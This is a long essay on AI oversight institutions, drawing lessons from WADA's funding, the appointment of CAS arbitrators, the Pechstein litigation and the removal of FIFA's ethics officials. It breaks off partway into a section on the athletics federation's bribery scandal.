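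In an undated release, WADA thanked China, Egypt, India and Saudi Arabia for extra contributions, partly for its investigations department, and thanked the IOC for matching them. Qatar gave $1.5 million for research on top of annual dues of just over $200,000, according to FrancsJeux's *Qatar provides additional funding to Lama*. There is no sign that any of these governments got anything in return. But voluntary donors can stop at any time without breaking a promise, so a body that replaces dues with gifts may become more dependent on its funders.

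### Five developers and one budget

The United States was due to pay $3.6 million towards WADA's 2024 budget. That was 13.6% of the $26.5 million due from governments, but only 6.8% of the $53 million total that a matching sum from the Olympic movement would have produced. News reports sometimes confuse the two percentages. If the United States withheld its payment and the IOC withheld its matching $3.6 million, WADA would lose $7.2 million, which is 13.6% of the total.

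Suppose a body ruling on AI safety disputes costs $50 million a year and five developers pay $10 million each. One of them could remove 20% of the budget by leaving, about three times the American share of WADA's. If the government matched the developers' money, each developer would pay only $5 million, or 10%, but a developer that left would still remove $10 million if the government matched only what developers actually paid, because the matching $5 million would go too.

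| | WADA without the United States | AI body, five developers pay everything | AI body, government matches five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer's own share of the budget | 6.8% | 20% | 10% |
| Share lost, including matching money | 13.6% | 20% | 20% |
| Reserve needed to survive three years without the payer | 41% of a year's budget | 60% | 60% |

The last row uses three years because the American refusal has lasted that long so far. The AI body would need $30 million in reserve to get through a dispute of that length without cutting anything, or $60 million if two developers left together.

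Governments that fund WADA often want it to be strict with each other's athletes, so they rarely all want the same leniency. Five AI developers funding an adjudicator would probably all prefer a looser standard for, say, loss of control, even though they compete hard, so two of them might well leave together.

A reserve covers missed payments only temporarily, and someone still has to refill it. A levy required by law would address the refusal to pay, because a developer that withheld its $10 million would owe a debt that a court could collect. If collection took six months, the body would be short $5 million, which a reserve of 10% of its budget would cover. WADA's dues are nominally compulsory, since governments accept them as part of the UNESCO anti-doping arrangements, but WADA's main penalty for not paying is the loss of a seat.

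With a levy, the danger would come from whoever sets the rate. If the money passed through Congress's annual spending bills, lawmakers could attach a condition to it, as they did to WADA's $3.7 million. So the money should go straight from the developers to the body, at a rate fixed by law for several years. A levy proportional to revenue would be fairer to small companies, but it could leave one very large developer paying far more than 20%.

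There are less legalistic ways to protect a budget. Vaughan and Ordway suggest financing WADA from an independent trust that takes a small percentage of sport's broadcasting, sponsorship or ticket revenue, or from a levy on professional athletes' earnings. Many player associations reject the levy until athletes get a share of the revenue. A trust can also hold the money in advance, as the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board does.

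### Paying for AI evaluators

According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), participation in Hassabis's standards body would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling models in the United States. The body's finances would be at greater risk during the voluntary period, because it would still be building its reputation and any developer could leave. It would need a reserve most then, and could rely on the levy once participation became compulsory.

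Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom used to advise US agencies on AI, want different funders for different parts of the work. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. One suggested pairing is the RAND Corporation, for its national security expertise, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

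Letting developers pay for test rigs is sensible, because a developer gains little from this unless it can also influence the passing score. It is less clear where neutral money would come from. Government money doesn't favor one company over another, but it depends on who is in power, and the WADA dispute shows how a legislature can use funding as leverage. Some charities also have a financial interest. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns a large part of OpenAI.

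The proposal is also vague about who would pay for the evaluations themselves, where a developer has the most to gain from a favorable result. It calls for multi-year financial commitments from developers and access to their models, including unreleased ones. Each agreement would include both, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either.

Multi-year commitments from developers would help. WADA's dues are payable every December, so a government can withhold them every year. A developer with four years left on a contract would not have that annual opportunity, and a court can enforce a contract against a company far more easily than anyone can collect dues from the United States. The commitments should expire in different years so that the five developers can't all renegotiate at once.

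If money is tied to access, a developer that breaks the agreement deprives the evaluator of a fifth of its income and its access to one of the most important companies at once. It would be safer for the law to guarantee access whether or not the developer has paid, because a developer that might want to avoid examination could otherwise do so by withholding its dues. The first stage of WADA's response to the American refusal to pay is a reasonable model. WADA took away the government's seat but kept applying the Code to American athletes.

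Nguyen and colleagues compare developers who fund their own evaluators to companies that pay for their own credit ratings. A rating agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay it, and the company selling the bond usually chooses and pays the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. They knew that a seller unhappy with one agency's likely grade could go to another.

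This fits some AI proposals much better than others. Under the FRONTIER Act a large developer would hire its own auditor each year, and in California a developer will be able to choose among approved verifiers. Both arrangements let developers look for a lenient reviewer, although under the federal bill a verifier could at least lose its licence for approving a dangerous model. With a single standards body modelled on FINRA, developers could not go elsewhere for a better grade, so their main leverage would be the threat to stop paying, which a levy could remove.

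Sport also has a version of the rating-agency model. The International Testing Agency (ITA) earns most of its income from more than 70 sports bodies that hire it, and the IOC's contribution had fallen to 9% of the agency's budget by 2024, according to an IOC statement that ADAS, Serbia's anti-doping agency, reposted. The Olympic movement covers any shortfall, which was 2.1 million Swiss francs in 2025, according to the ITA's audited accounts (2026). Because of this guarantee, losing one client need not ruin the agency, which should help it be strict. The IOC presents its falling contribution as evidence of greater financial independence. The agency is more independent of the IOC as a result, but also more reliant on the federations whose athletes it tests.

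CAS gets more than half its revenue from its users but avoids this problem because both sides of a dispute pay. An arbitrator who favoured one side would disappoint the other. An AI auditor usually has only one customer, and no opposing party is paying for a stricter answer. If AI bodies let developers hire their own examiners, someone else should at least have the right to challenge a clean report, as WADA could when USADA accepted the oxtail ruling.

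## Who appoints the judges and the boards

A federation that paid nothing towards a case could still sway it by choosing the people who decide it, or the people who appoint them. Sports bodies have had this kind of influence over CAS since it opened, and have given up part of it, mostly after courts raised objections.

### Gundel and Lazutina

In the early 1990s the IOC funded CAS and chose 15 of its 60 arbitrators. The IOC president chose another 15, and the federations and national Olympic committees chose the rest. In the 1993 Gundel case, the Swiss Federal Tribunal therefore treated CAS as independent only where the IOC was not a party, according to Practical Law's *Arbitration at the Court of Arbitration for Sport* (2024).

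That was a serious gap, since the IOC disqualifies athletes at the Olympics and CAS was supposed to hear their appeals. On 22 June 1994 the IOC and the associations of federations and national Olympic committees signed the Paris Agreement, which created ICAS. Kéba Mbaye, the IOC member who had led CAS since 1984, became the new council's first president, so the leadership changed less than the new statutes suggested.

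On 27 May 2003 the Swiss judges ruled on a case against the IOC itself. Larisa Lazutina and Olga Danilova, two Russian cross-country skiers who had lost results at the 2002 Winter Olympics for doping, argued that CAS still depended on the IOC and that its list of arbitrators gave them no real choice. The judges rejected both arguments. In a passage quoted by the Swedish law professor Johan Lindholm in *CAS Arbitrators and Their Relationships* (2019), they reasoned that the list had to contain at least 150 names and then had about 200, so an athlete had a genuine choice even after allowing for nationality, language and sport.

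The judgment gave CAS the legal standing it had lacked in IOC cases. The point about the list is weaker, because a list of 200 arbitrators offers little choice if a few of them get most of the work.

### Who sits on ICAS

Today ICAS has 22 members, all lawyers, who serve renewable four-year terms. Under the published CAS statutes, the seats are filled in stages. The examples in the table come from the membership CAS announced for 2023 to 2026.

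| Seats | Who chooses | Some of the members |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The federations: five by the summer sports, one by the winter sports | FIFA's chief legal officer; the Premier League's general counsel |
| 4 | The association of national Olympic committees | John Coates, then an IOC vice president; a former president of the International Bar Association |
| 4 | The IOC | A former judge of the European Court of Human Rights; a judge of the International Court of Justice |
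| 4 | The 14 members above, "with a view to safeguarding the interests of the athletes" | A director of the Dutch footballers' union; the president of the Canadian Olympic Committee |
| 4 | The 18 members above, from people independent of the bodies that chose the others | A former Swiss federal judge; a former chief justice of Brazil |

Sports bodies choose 14 of the 22 members of the International Council of Arbitration for Sport (ICAS) directly, and those 14 start the process that fills the other eight seats. No athletes' organisation chooses anyone. Tricia Smith, who holds one of the athletes' seats, rowed at four Olympics, but she was also an IOC member and ran Canada's Olympic committee when ICAS announced the list of members. She may be very fair to athletes, but an athlete in a dispute with an Olympic committee would not have picked her as a representative.

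In *The rules of the game* (2015), Duval counted 13 of the then 20 members with past or present ties to sports bodies, and none with ties to an organisation representing athletes. The Dutch union director, Louis Everard, is an improvement on that. But the 2022 reform gave both of its new seats to the summer federations, according to CAS's *Code of Sports-related Arbitration* (2022), which raised the sports bodies' direct share from 60% to 64%. Conventus Law reports that the purpose was to represent football better. Football did supply 77% of CAS's cases in 2025, by FIFA's count (2026), but players are part of football too, and the new seats could have gone to them.

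FIFA's position is the most awkward. CAS received 346 appeals against decisions of FIFA's bodies in 2025, and FIFA took part in 43% of them, or about 150, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *CAS appeals against FIFA decisions up 6%* (2026). FIFA's chief legal officer must step aside when ICAS makes a decision about one of those cases, but the statutes do not stop him from voting on the list that supplies arbitrators for all of them.

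ICAS approves the list of CAS arbitrators by a simple majority, so the 14 members chosen by sports bodies could approve it alone. Changing the CAS rules takes two-thirds of the council, or 15 votes, so those members would need one more vote.

IOC insiders also led ICAS for most of its history. Coates, its president from 2010, remained an IOC vice president until the Paris Olympics in 2024 and an IOC member until the end of that year, as he noted in the ICAS annual report. He resigned as ICAS president in 2025. Michael Lenard, a former Olympic handball player and former vice president of the US Olympic Committee, is acting president until an election scheduled for May 2027.

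### The list, the chair and the lawyer with two jobs

CAS keeps a closed list of arbitrators, so parties can nominate only people whom ICAS has approved. The list now has more than 450 names, according to CAS's *The Court*. Each arbitrator needs legal training, experience in sports law or arbitration, and a good knowledge of sport. A five-member commission proposes the names. Two of its members must hold athletes' or independent seats on ICAS, and the other three are the heads of CAS's divisions.

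A closed list of arbitrators who know the rules makes cases faster, which helps at the Olympics, where CAS tries to rule within 24 hours. It also prevents parties from appointing unqualified friends. But people who know sport well have usually worked in it. Play the Game's *The secretive life of the Court of Arbitration for Sport* (2021) found 44 sports officials among the 418 arbitrators then listed, and more than 200 people who sat on disciplinary or similar commissions of sports bodies.

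An arbitrator also depends on ICAS to stay on the list. Terms last four years and ICAS can decline to renew them, much as FIFA replaced its chief ethics judge in 2017 by not renominating him. ICAS can also remove an arbitrator whose action "affects the reputation of ICAS and/or CAS", which could cover an unpopular ruling as well as a bribe.

On a three-person appeal panel, each side nominates one arbitrator. The president of CAS's appeals division then consults the two nominees and appoints the chair. If each nominee leans towards the side that nominated them, the chair decides the case, which gives the division president considerable power over the outcome. Duval points out that Thomas Bach held this job until 2013, while he was a prominent IOC member. He became IOC president that year. CAS later said that it had chosen all its division heads from outside the Olympic movement. The current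 head of appeals, Corinne Schmidhauser, used to run Switzerland's anti-doping agency and sat on the international ski federation's legal committee until 2014, according to her biography on the CAS website. The winter federations appointed her to ICAS.

CAS also used to let the same lawyer argue before one panel and sit on another. Such a lawyer could write a ruling that would help a client in a later case, or go easy on a colleague who might soon be judging a client's case. The statutes now forbid arbitrators from acting as counsel or experts for a party before CAS. The ban does not mention an arbitrator's law partners, so a firm can still have one partner on the arbitrator list and another arguing cases.

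### Counting the appointments

The best evidence on how appointment works in practice is Lindholm's *Can't Buy Me Arbitrator Love?* (2025), which draws on 1,471 published appeal awards from 1986 to 2022, each by a panel with two party nominees and a chair. Lindholm estimates that these are slightly more than half of all such awards.

Of the 688 people who had ever been on the list, 24 received half of all appointments. Lindholm calls such frequent appointees super-arbitrators. Appellants who nominated one won 55% of the time, compared with 48% for those who did not. After controlling for case type, year and whether a sports body had appealed, he found that a super-arbitrator raised a side's chances by about 30%. That figure probably refers to the odds, since going from 48% to 55% raises the odds by about a third. Respondents gained about as much from having one.

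He then scored arbitrators on how often their past panels had confirmed or increased penalties and, separately, on how often those panels had ruled for sports bodies. Parties won more often when their nominee's record matched their interests. International sports bodies such as WADA and FIFA were better than athletes and clubs at finding such nominees, and also got more super-arbitrators. Athletes who hired more lawyers, or more experienced ones, could narrow the gap in super-arbitrators but not the gap in matching records.

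International sports bodies won 83% of the appeals they brought, while other appellants won 47%. Some of this difference must come from selection, because a federation with good lawyers appeals the cases it expects to win. Lindholm's scores also depend on which cases an arbitrator heard. CAS awards rarely reveal how each arbitrator voted, so he had to credit every member with the panel's result, and an arbitrator who happened to sit on several cases with strong evidence of doping would look tough on doping. He could calculate the discipline score for only about 43% of the nominations. So the study shows that nominees' records predict results, but it can't show that the nominees caused those results.

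CAS appointments are concentrated among a small group of arbitrators. Agbakoba-Onyejianya and Afolabi, in *Balancing Expertise, Opportunity and Global Representation in Sports Arbitration*, report CAS's own figures from 2022 onwards, in which about 20% of arbitrators handled about 60% of cases. Lindholm's 2019 chapter found that WADA had nominated Quentin Byrne-Sutton in 15.6% of its cases, and that the IOC had nominated Dirk-Reiner Martens in 20.5% of its own. The International Bar Association's guidelines treat two nominations by the same party within three years as a possible conflict of interest. Sethna (2019), in *A data analysis of the arbitrators, cases and sports*, described an "old boys club" of sorts but thought there might be good reasons for it. One innocent reason is that parties on both sides want experienced arbitrators.

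CAS now publishes the names of the arbitrators in each appeal registered since April 2023, and it last updated the list in May 2026, according to Football Legal's *CAS Publishes List of Arbitrators since April 2023* (2026). Duval had asked for something like this in 2015. The list should help athletes' lawyers who are new to CAS, although a federation that has appeared there in many cases will still know more about the arbitrators.

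### Claudia Pechstein

Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater with five Olympic gold medals, spent sixteen years fighting a two-year ban. In February 2009 the International Skating Union (ISU) found unusually high levels of reticulocytes, or young red blood cells, in her blood. Blood doping can cause this, but so can some illnesses. The ISU banned her without ever finding a banned substance, and CAS upheld the ban in November 2009. She blamed an inherited blood condition, and several specialists later supported her. The Swiss Federal Tribunal rejected her appeals in 2010.

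She then sued for damages in Munich, arguing that she had never freely agreed to go to CAS because skaters who refused to sign the arbitration clause could not compete. A regional court dismissed her claim in 2014, but in January 2015 the higher regional court sided with her. It held that the ISU, as a monopoly, had broken competition law by making skaters accept a tribunal whose arbitrators owed their places mostly to sports bodies. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Booked Sports Arbitration* (2017) quotes the finding that the CAS rules "did not provide for a fair balance" between the two sides' influence.

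The ruling threatened CAS across Germany, and potentially elsewhere, until the Federal Court of Justice overturned it in June 2016. The federal judges considered CAS a genuine arbitral tribunal. They did not see athletes and federations as opposing camps, because they thought both had an interest in fighting doping. Despite winning, CAS promised to listen to its users' suggestions and consider reforms, according to LawInSport's *The dichotomy and future of sports arbitration*.

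Pechstein had also taken Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled on 2 October 2018. The court agreed with her that arbitration at CAS was compulsory, since her only alternative was to give up earning a living from skating. CAS therefore had to meet the standards of a fair trial. The court found that CAS had fallen short in one respect, by refusing her a public hearing, and awarded her €8,000.

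She lost on independence. The majority accepted that sports organisations had "real influence" over the choice of arbitrators, but would not infer that the arbitrators on the list were biased. It required her to show that the individuals who judged her lacked independence. Two of the seven judges, Helen Keller and Georgios Serghides, dissented. They considered the organisations' influence "disproportionate and unjustified" and thought the selection system was enough for a violation, whoever sat on the panel.

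Germany's Federal Constitutional Court revived Pechstein's damages claim in 2022. It annulled the 2016 judgment because the 2009 CAS rules had not guaranteed a public hearing, and sent the case back to Munich. CAS had by then changed those rules so that athletes in disciplinary cases can ask for a public hearing. Pechstein and the ISU settled in January 2025, so no German court decided whether the ISU owed her damages.

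### Influence over a list and bias in a case

Judges Keller and Serghides had the better argument, mainly because the majority's test requires evidence that is hard for athletes to get. An athlete who must prove that a particular arbitrator is biased needs to know how that arbitrator has voted. CAS awards usually don't show this, and Play the Game estimated that CAS had published only about 30% of its awards over two decades. An ICAS commission decides any challenge the athlete makes to an arbitrator.

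Sports bodies still lose many cases despite their influence over the list. Athletes, clubs and other appellants from outside the international bodies won 47% of the appeals in Lindholm's sample, far more than they would have won if the tribunal simply did what federations wanted. Most of the decisions they overturned came from sports bodies.

A small advantage repeated over many cases seems more likely. If the difference between 48% and 55% comes from the choice of nominee, a federation with 100 cases gains about seven results, while an athlete with one case will never know whether it mattered. This can happen without the nominee being corrupt. Lindholm also cites an experiment in which arbitrators decided an invented case. Those who believed one party had appointed them were more likely to favour that party than those who believed both had.

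He would abolish party nominations, appoint judges to CAS for fixed periods and assign them to cases at random. Federations would lose the advantage they gain from their skill at picking nominees. The makeup of the list would also matter more, because every panel would be drawn from it at random. If sports bodies still dominated ICAS, they would have more influence over the average panel than they do now, so ICAS would have to change first.

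Under Duval's proposal, sports bodies would choose four members of the International Council of Arbitration for Sport (ICAS), athletes' representatives would choose four, and those eight would together choose the other 12. Members would also give up their posts in sport. The proposal's weakness is that the two groups of four could refuse each other's candidates indefinitely. An outsider, such as the president of a national supreme court, could fill any seat still empty after a few months.

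### WADA's board

Athletes have similar complaints about who sits on WADA's board and executive committee, which oversee the rules that tribunals apply. In November 2020 the executive committee set up a group to review WADA's governance. According to WADA, the group had an independent chair, two experts proposed by governments, two proposed by the sports movement, and two athletes. The second athlete joined in March 2021, after the executive committee agreed to the addition.

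Fourteen athlete groups and 14 national anti-doping organisations, including those of the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, objected that they lacked proper representation in WADA's governance or in the review of it. In a joint statement published by USADA, *Athlete Groups and Anti-Doping-Leaders Join Forces to Call for further reforms*, they pointed out that athletes undergo all the tests and national agencies carry out most of them. By their account, WADA replied that engaging and empowering athletes was already its priority.

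Sport Resolutions' *WADA Foundation Board approves changes to Statutes and Governance Regulations* reported that the foundation board then grew from 38 members to 42, with two seats for elected members of WADA's Athlete Council and two for representatives of the national agencies. Four seats out of 42 give the two groups very little voting power. The board also extended the president's first term from three years to six, with a possible final term of three, saying this would make room for a cooling-off period and a formal election. A longer term means fewer campaigns, which helps a president stand up to the governments and sports bodies that vote, but athletes also have to wait longer to replace a bad president.

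The athletes have a stronger claim to seats than the agencies. WADA supervises the agencies, so an agency with a vote on the board helps to govern its own supervisor. Governments and federations already help to govern theirs, which makes it hard to refuse the agencies, but giving the agencies more seats would not make WADA more independent. An AI body would face the same choice with developers, who know a great deal and should probably have a few seats. But if developers chose 14 of 22 members, as sports bodies do at ICAS, it would be hard to persuade anyone else that the rulings were neutral.

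### Trump v. Slaughter

The US Congress used to have a simple way to protect an adjudicator from political capture. It could set up a commission whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this in Humphrey's Executor (1935), and Congress relied on that ruling when it set up many later agencies.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in a case brought by Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission member whom Donald Trump had fired. The vote was six to three, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise presidential power, so that voters can hold the president responsible for those officials' actions. Presidents can now dismiss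 the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

This undermines the FINRA model in particular, because FINRA answers to the SEC, whose commissioners the president can now fire. If an AI tribunal worked the same way, a president who disliked a ruling against a favoured developer could replace the officials who review it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, notes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that the version the Treasury wanted by September would report to a Treasury official, which is no better.

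There are some ways around the ruling, though each has a drawback. Roberts named the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as bodies without executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the Court ruled the same day that Trump had not given Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, a proper chance to argue against her dismissal. Since Roberts placed federal courts outside executive power, Congress could give AI disputes to a specialised federal court. Its judges would have life tenure, but presidents would choose them, and the court could hear only cases brought to it.

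The majority also left room for independent agencies that help Congress with its own work, in a passage quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Such an agency could probably investigate an incident like the Hugging Face hack and publish its findings, but it could not fine anyone. The ruling concerns the president's powers, so a state could still protect its own officials from dismissal. California, where most of the big developers are based, could give an AI commissioner a fixed term. A private tribunal that developers accept by contract, as federations accept CAS, would have no federal officials for a president to fire.

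### The accountants' veto

Gadinis prefers a private body, and takes his design from accounting. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for 25 years it was, in his words, "a club". The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 the profession replaced it with a board whose members worked full-time, left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over appointments but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. The United States has its own standards board with a similar design.

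Regulators have only an indirect veto over the people who write the standards. They approve the foundation's trustees, and the trustees appoint the standard-writers. A regulator that dislikes a standard therefore can't dismiss the people who wrote it. It would have to block new trustees for years and hope that those it did approve made different appointments. In the AI version, the president's officials could keep an obvious industry lobbyist off the board, but they could not fire a member over a ruling they disliked.

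But a veto can also shut down a tribunal. Members of the World Trade Organization appoint the judges of its appeals body by consensus, so any one of them can block a candidate. The United States blocked every appointment from 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new appeal. An AI tribunal should let its members stay until their successors arrive, and allow each outside power only a couple of vetoes per vacancy. Sharing the veto among several powers would also help, because if only American agencies held it, then after the Slaughter ruling the president would effectively hold it alone.

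Accounting standard-setters don't judge disputes, either. They write rules that auditors, regulators and courts apply to companies. Gadinis wants a written standard for frontier developers and a corps of auditors to check compliance. That would be useful, but someone would still have to settle disagreements between a developer and its auditor. That person could be appointed by the same method, provided that the people who wrote the standard did not also sit as judges.

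### A small pool of AI experts

Full-time members willing to cut ties with their firms would be harder to find in AI than they are in accounting. Few people can judge whether a frontier model's safeguards work, and many of them learned how at the companies whose models they would be judging. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, previously worked at OpenAI, and Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR and the institute also rely on developers for access to models. Gadinis reports that this spring METR had a month of access to unreleased models at four laboratories.

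These ties don't prove leniency, just as a seat on a disciplinary commission doesn't prove that a CAS arbitrator favours federations. A former employee may be a laboratory's harshest critic. But former employees may also hold shares in the company they left, which is rare among retired sports officials, and they may want to return to the industry.

Suppose 100 people are qualified to judge a dispute about loss of control, and each of five developers has employed or funded 15 of them, with no overlap. Excluding only people with ties to the developer in the dispute would leave 85. That rule would be too weak, because the developers would probably all prefer a looser standard, and someone with ties to a rival might share that preference or favor the rival. Excluding everyone with ties to any developer would leave 25. If appointments in a pool of 100 were as concentrated as they are at CAS, three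 or four people would get half of them.

Sport partly solves this problem by using arbitrators who are not scientists. CAS arbitrators need legal training, and the panel in the Knighton case heard chemists as witnesses, whom the opposing side could question. An AI tribunal could likewise appoint lawyers, retired judges or perhaps statisticians with no history in the industry, who would serve a single long term and receive cases at random. People from the laboratories would testify and disclose their shares and past employers.

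The drawback is that judges who can't test the evidence themselves may believe whichever side has the more impressive experts, which will usually be the developer. The tribunal should therefore have money to hire its own experts. It could draw them from the 25 without ties, who would be too few to staff every panel but could probably advise on the hardest cases.

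## Ethics committees and integrity units

CAS arbitrators mostly judge athletes and clubs, but ethics committees and integrity units sometimes judge the people who run the sport. Those people usually choose the members of these bodies, fund their work and decide whose terms are renewed. FIFA and the athletics federation each lost a president to a corruption scandal, and the bodies meant to police the presidents' successors have fared very differently.

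### FIFA's two chambers

FIFA set up an ethics committee in 2006. In July 2012, after bribery allegations over the votes that gave the 2018 World Cup to Russia and the 2022 tournament to Qatar, it split the committee in two. An investigatory chamber, led by Michael Garcia, a former chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, would gather evidence and recommend charges. An adjudicatory chamber, led by the Munich judge Hans-Joachim Eckert, would decide cases and set penalties.

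Garcia's biggest inquiry was into how Russia and Qatar had won their World Cup bids. In September 2014 he gave Eckert a report of more than 400 pages. Eckert kept it confidential and in November published a 42-page summary, in which he found nothing serious enough to reopen the votes. Within hours Garcia complained that the summary misrepresented his findings. FIFA's appeal committee refused to consider the complaint because the summary was not a decision that could be appealed, and Garcia resigned the next day.

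FIFA's rules protected witnesses and limited what Eckert could release. But Garcia had no way to publish his own findings, and nobody outside FIFA could check which of the two men was right. FIFA published the full report only in June 2017, after the German newspaper *Bild* had obtained a copy.

The committee did better a year after Garcia left. In 2011 Sepp Blatter, FIFA's president, had approved a payment of two million Swiss francs to Michel Platini, the head of European football and the favourite to succeed him. Both men said it was for advice Platini had given about a decade earlier. The committee suspended them in October 2015. Eckert opened formal proceedings in November, according to Business Recorder's *Football*, and in December he banned each man for eight years. FIFA's appeal committee cut the bans to six years, and CAS later cut Platini's to four. Swiss courts acquitted both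 men in 2022 and again in 2025, but the ethics committee had banned them for conflicts of interest and an improper gift, not for a crime.

FIFA's in-house committee ended the careers of football's two most powerful officials, but outside pressure helped. Swiss prosecutors had opened a criminal case two weeks before the first suspensions, and after that FIFA would have found it very hard to do nothing.

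### The removals of 2017

Gianni Infantino succeeded Blatter in February 2016. At his first full Congress that May, the member associations let FIFA's ruling Council, which he chairs, appoint and dismiss members of the supposedly independent committees. Domenico Scala, who led the audit and compliance committee, resigned in protest, as Warshaw recounts in *FIFA reform process in tatters after elimination of FIFA’s Ethics chiefs*. The ethics committee investigated Infantino that year over his expenses and private flights, and cleared him.

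According to World Soccer Talk's *FIFA to replace Blatter ethics judge* (2017), Infantino chaired a five-hour Council meeting in Bahrain on 9 May 2017. The Council decided not to renominate Eckert or Cornel Borbély, who had taken over from Garcia as chief investigator. Both wanted to stay and had passed the integrity checks. Eckert apparently found out on his flight to Bahrain. On 11 May the Congress approved their successors with 188 of 194 valid votes.

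FIFA gave no explanation at first. Infantino then said that the men had not been ousted, because their terms had ended, and that every region should have a share of the posts. "FIFA is not a German-Swiss club", he said, according to InDaily's *“Fake news”: Infantino slams criticism of “deeply honest” FIFA* (2017). The terms had ended, but the argument about regions explains only one of the two changes. A Colombian lawyer, Maria Claudia Rojas, replaced the Swiss investigator, while another European, Vassilios Skouris of Greece, replaced the German judge. Skouris was qualified for the post, having been president of the European Court of Justice for 12 years.

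Eckert and Borbély called the decision "clearly politically motivated". In their statement, printed in full in Play the Game's *FIFA ousts heads of ethics committee and governance* (2017), they counted 194 investigations since 2015 and more than 70 officials sentenced. They warned that their successors would need a long time to learn the files. Borbély said several hundred corruption cases were still pending, according to World Soccer Talk's *FIFA corruption fight 'setback' by purge of ethics team* (2017). Rojas promised to continue all of them. Even Reinhard Grindel, the German federation president and a member of Infantino's own Council, said this was no way to make such sensitive decisions, according to DW's *Infantino calls FIFA criticism 'fake news' but can't say why* (2017).

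The Council dropped a third official that week, and his case is harder to explain by geography. Miguel Maduro, a Portuguese former advocate general at the European Court of Justice, chaired the governance committee, which vetted candidates for FIFA posts. Infantino had opened the committee's first meeting in January 2017, where members discussed how to monitor Council elections (FIFA, 2017). Within weeks the committee ruled that Vitaly Mutko, a Russian deputy prime minister who was organising the 2018 World Cup, could not stand for the Council again because of his government post, and two months later Maduro lost his job.

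That September, Maduro told British members of parliament that FIFA's secretary general had urged him to find a way to let Mutko stand. FIFA said its administration and committees routinely talked to each other. In DW's interview *Former FIFA Ethics Committee Eckert*, Eckert found it hard not to see a connection between the ruling and the removal. According to Murray's *FIFA reforms dead and buried*, two of Maduro's colleagues on the committee resigned within days.

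Nobody has proved why the Council acted, and what happened next is only suggestive. When Swiss prosecutors opened a criminal case against Infantino in July 2020, over undocumented meetings with the country's attorney general, Rojas's chamber closed its own inquiry within three weeks for lack of a case. The previous chamber had taken two weeks to suspend Blatter. The prosecutors dropped the Infantino case in 2023, so Rojas may well have been right, but a chamber whose leaders Infantino had helped choose was poorly placed to convince anyone.

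### The peace prize

At the World Cup draw in Washington on 5 December 2025, FIFA president Gianni Infantino gave Donald Trump the first FIFA Peace Prize. FIFA's ethics code requires officials to stay politically neutral in their dealings with governments, and those who breach it can be banned for up to two years. Three days later the London human rights group FairSquare filed its *Complaint to the FIFA Ethics Committee* (2025), citing four of Infantino's public statements and asking the committee to investigate how the prize was created. Several news organisations had reported that Infantino created it without consulting the FIFA Council.

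The committee acknowledged the complaint on 12 December and said it could give no information about the proceedings. By September 2026, FairSquare had heard nothing more. Newsday reported FIFA's position that the ethics committee does not comment on potential cases. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee was investigating or had let the complaint lapse.

FairSquare also complained to the IOC, of which Infantino is a member. The IOC's ethics commission declined the case in July 2026, saying that each federation is independent, according to LAOLA1's *Beschwerde gegen FIFA-Präsident Gianni Infantino abgelehnt* (2026). FIFA's committee is therefore probably the only one that can judge FIFA's president for a breach of neutrality.

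During the 2026 World Cup, the American forward Folarin Balogun received a red card, which carries an automatic one-match ban. Trump called Infantino and asked for a review. FIFA's disciplinary committee, which is separate from the ethics committee, then suspended the ban, and Balogun played in the 4–1 loss to Belgium. Trump said he "didn't tell him what to do". *The Times* of London reported that the committee's chairman had decided the matter alone, although several members often hear important cases together.

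The Balogun case is one of eight incidents in FairSquare's *Joint complaint regarding FIFA President Gianni Infantino’s repeated breaches* (2026), which the group filed on 7 September on behalf of more than 100,000 people. Another is a now-abandoned plan to sell minority stakes in FIFA's commercial business to investors led by a firm that Joshua Kushner, the brother of Trump's son-in-law, founded. Infantino apologised to the Council in October for "mistakes" over that plan but did not give the details his critics wanted, according to PBS News' *Infantino apologizes to FIFA Council for World Cup furor* (2026).

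In October, Norway's football association filed one complaint with FIFA's ethics committee about Infantino's conduct and another with its governance, audit and compliance committee about whether FIFA's internal controls had worked (Brown, 2026, *Norwegian FA challenges FIFA leadership with twin committee filings*). A FIFA committee may find the second complaint easier to answer because it doesn't require finding the president guilty. A member association is also harder to ignore than a pressure group.

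### Bribes at the athletics federation

Lamine Diack of Senegal led the athletics federation, then called the IAAF, from 1999 to 2015. Around 2011 its new programme for monitoring athletes' blood over time began to flag leading Russians as probable dopers. Diack brought in his personal legal adviser, Habib Cissé, to handle these cases instead of the federation's anti-doping department, which would normally have pursued them, and the cases slowed down or stopped.

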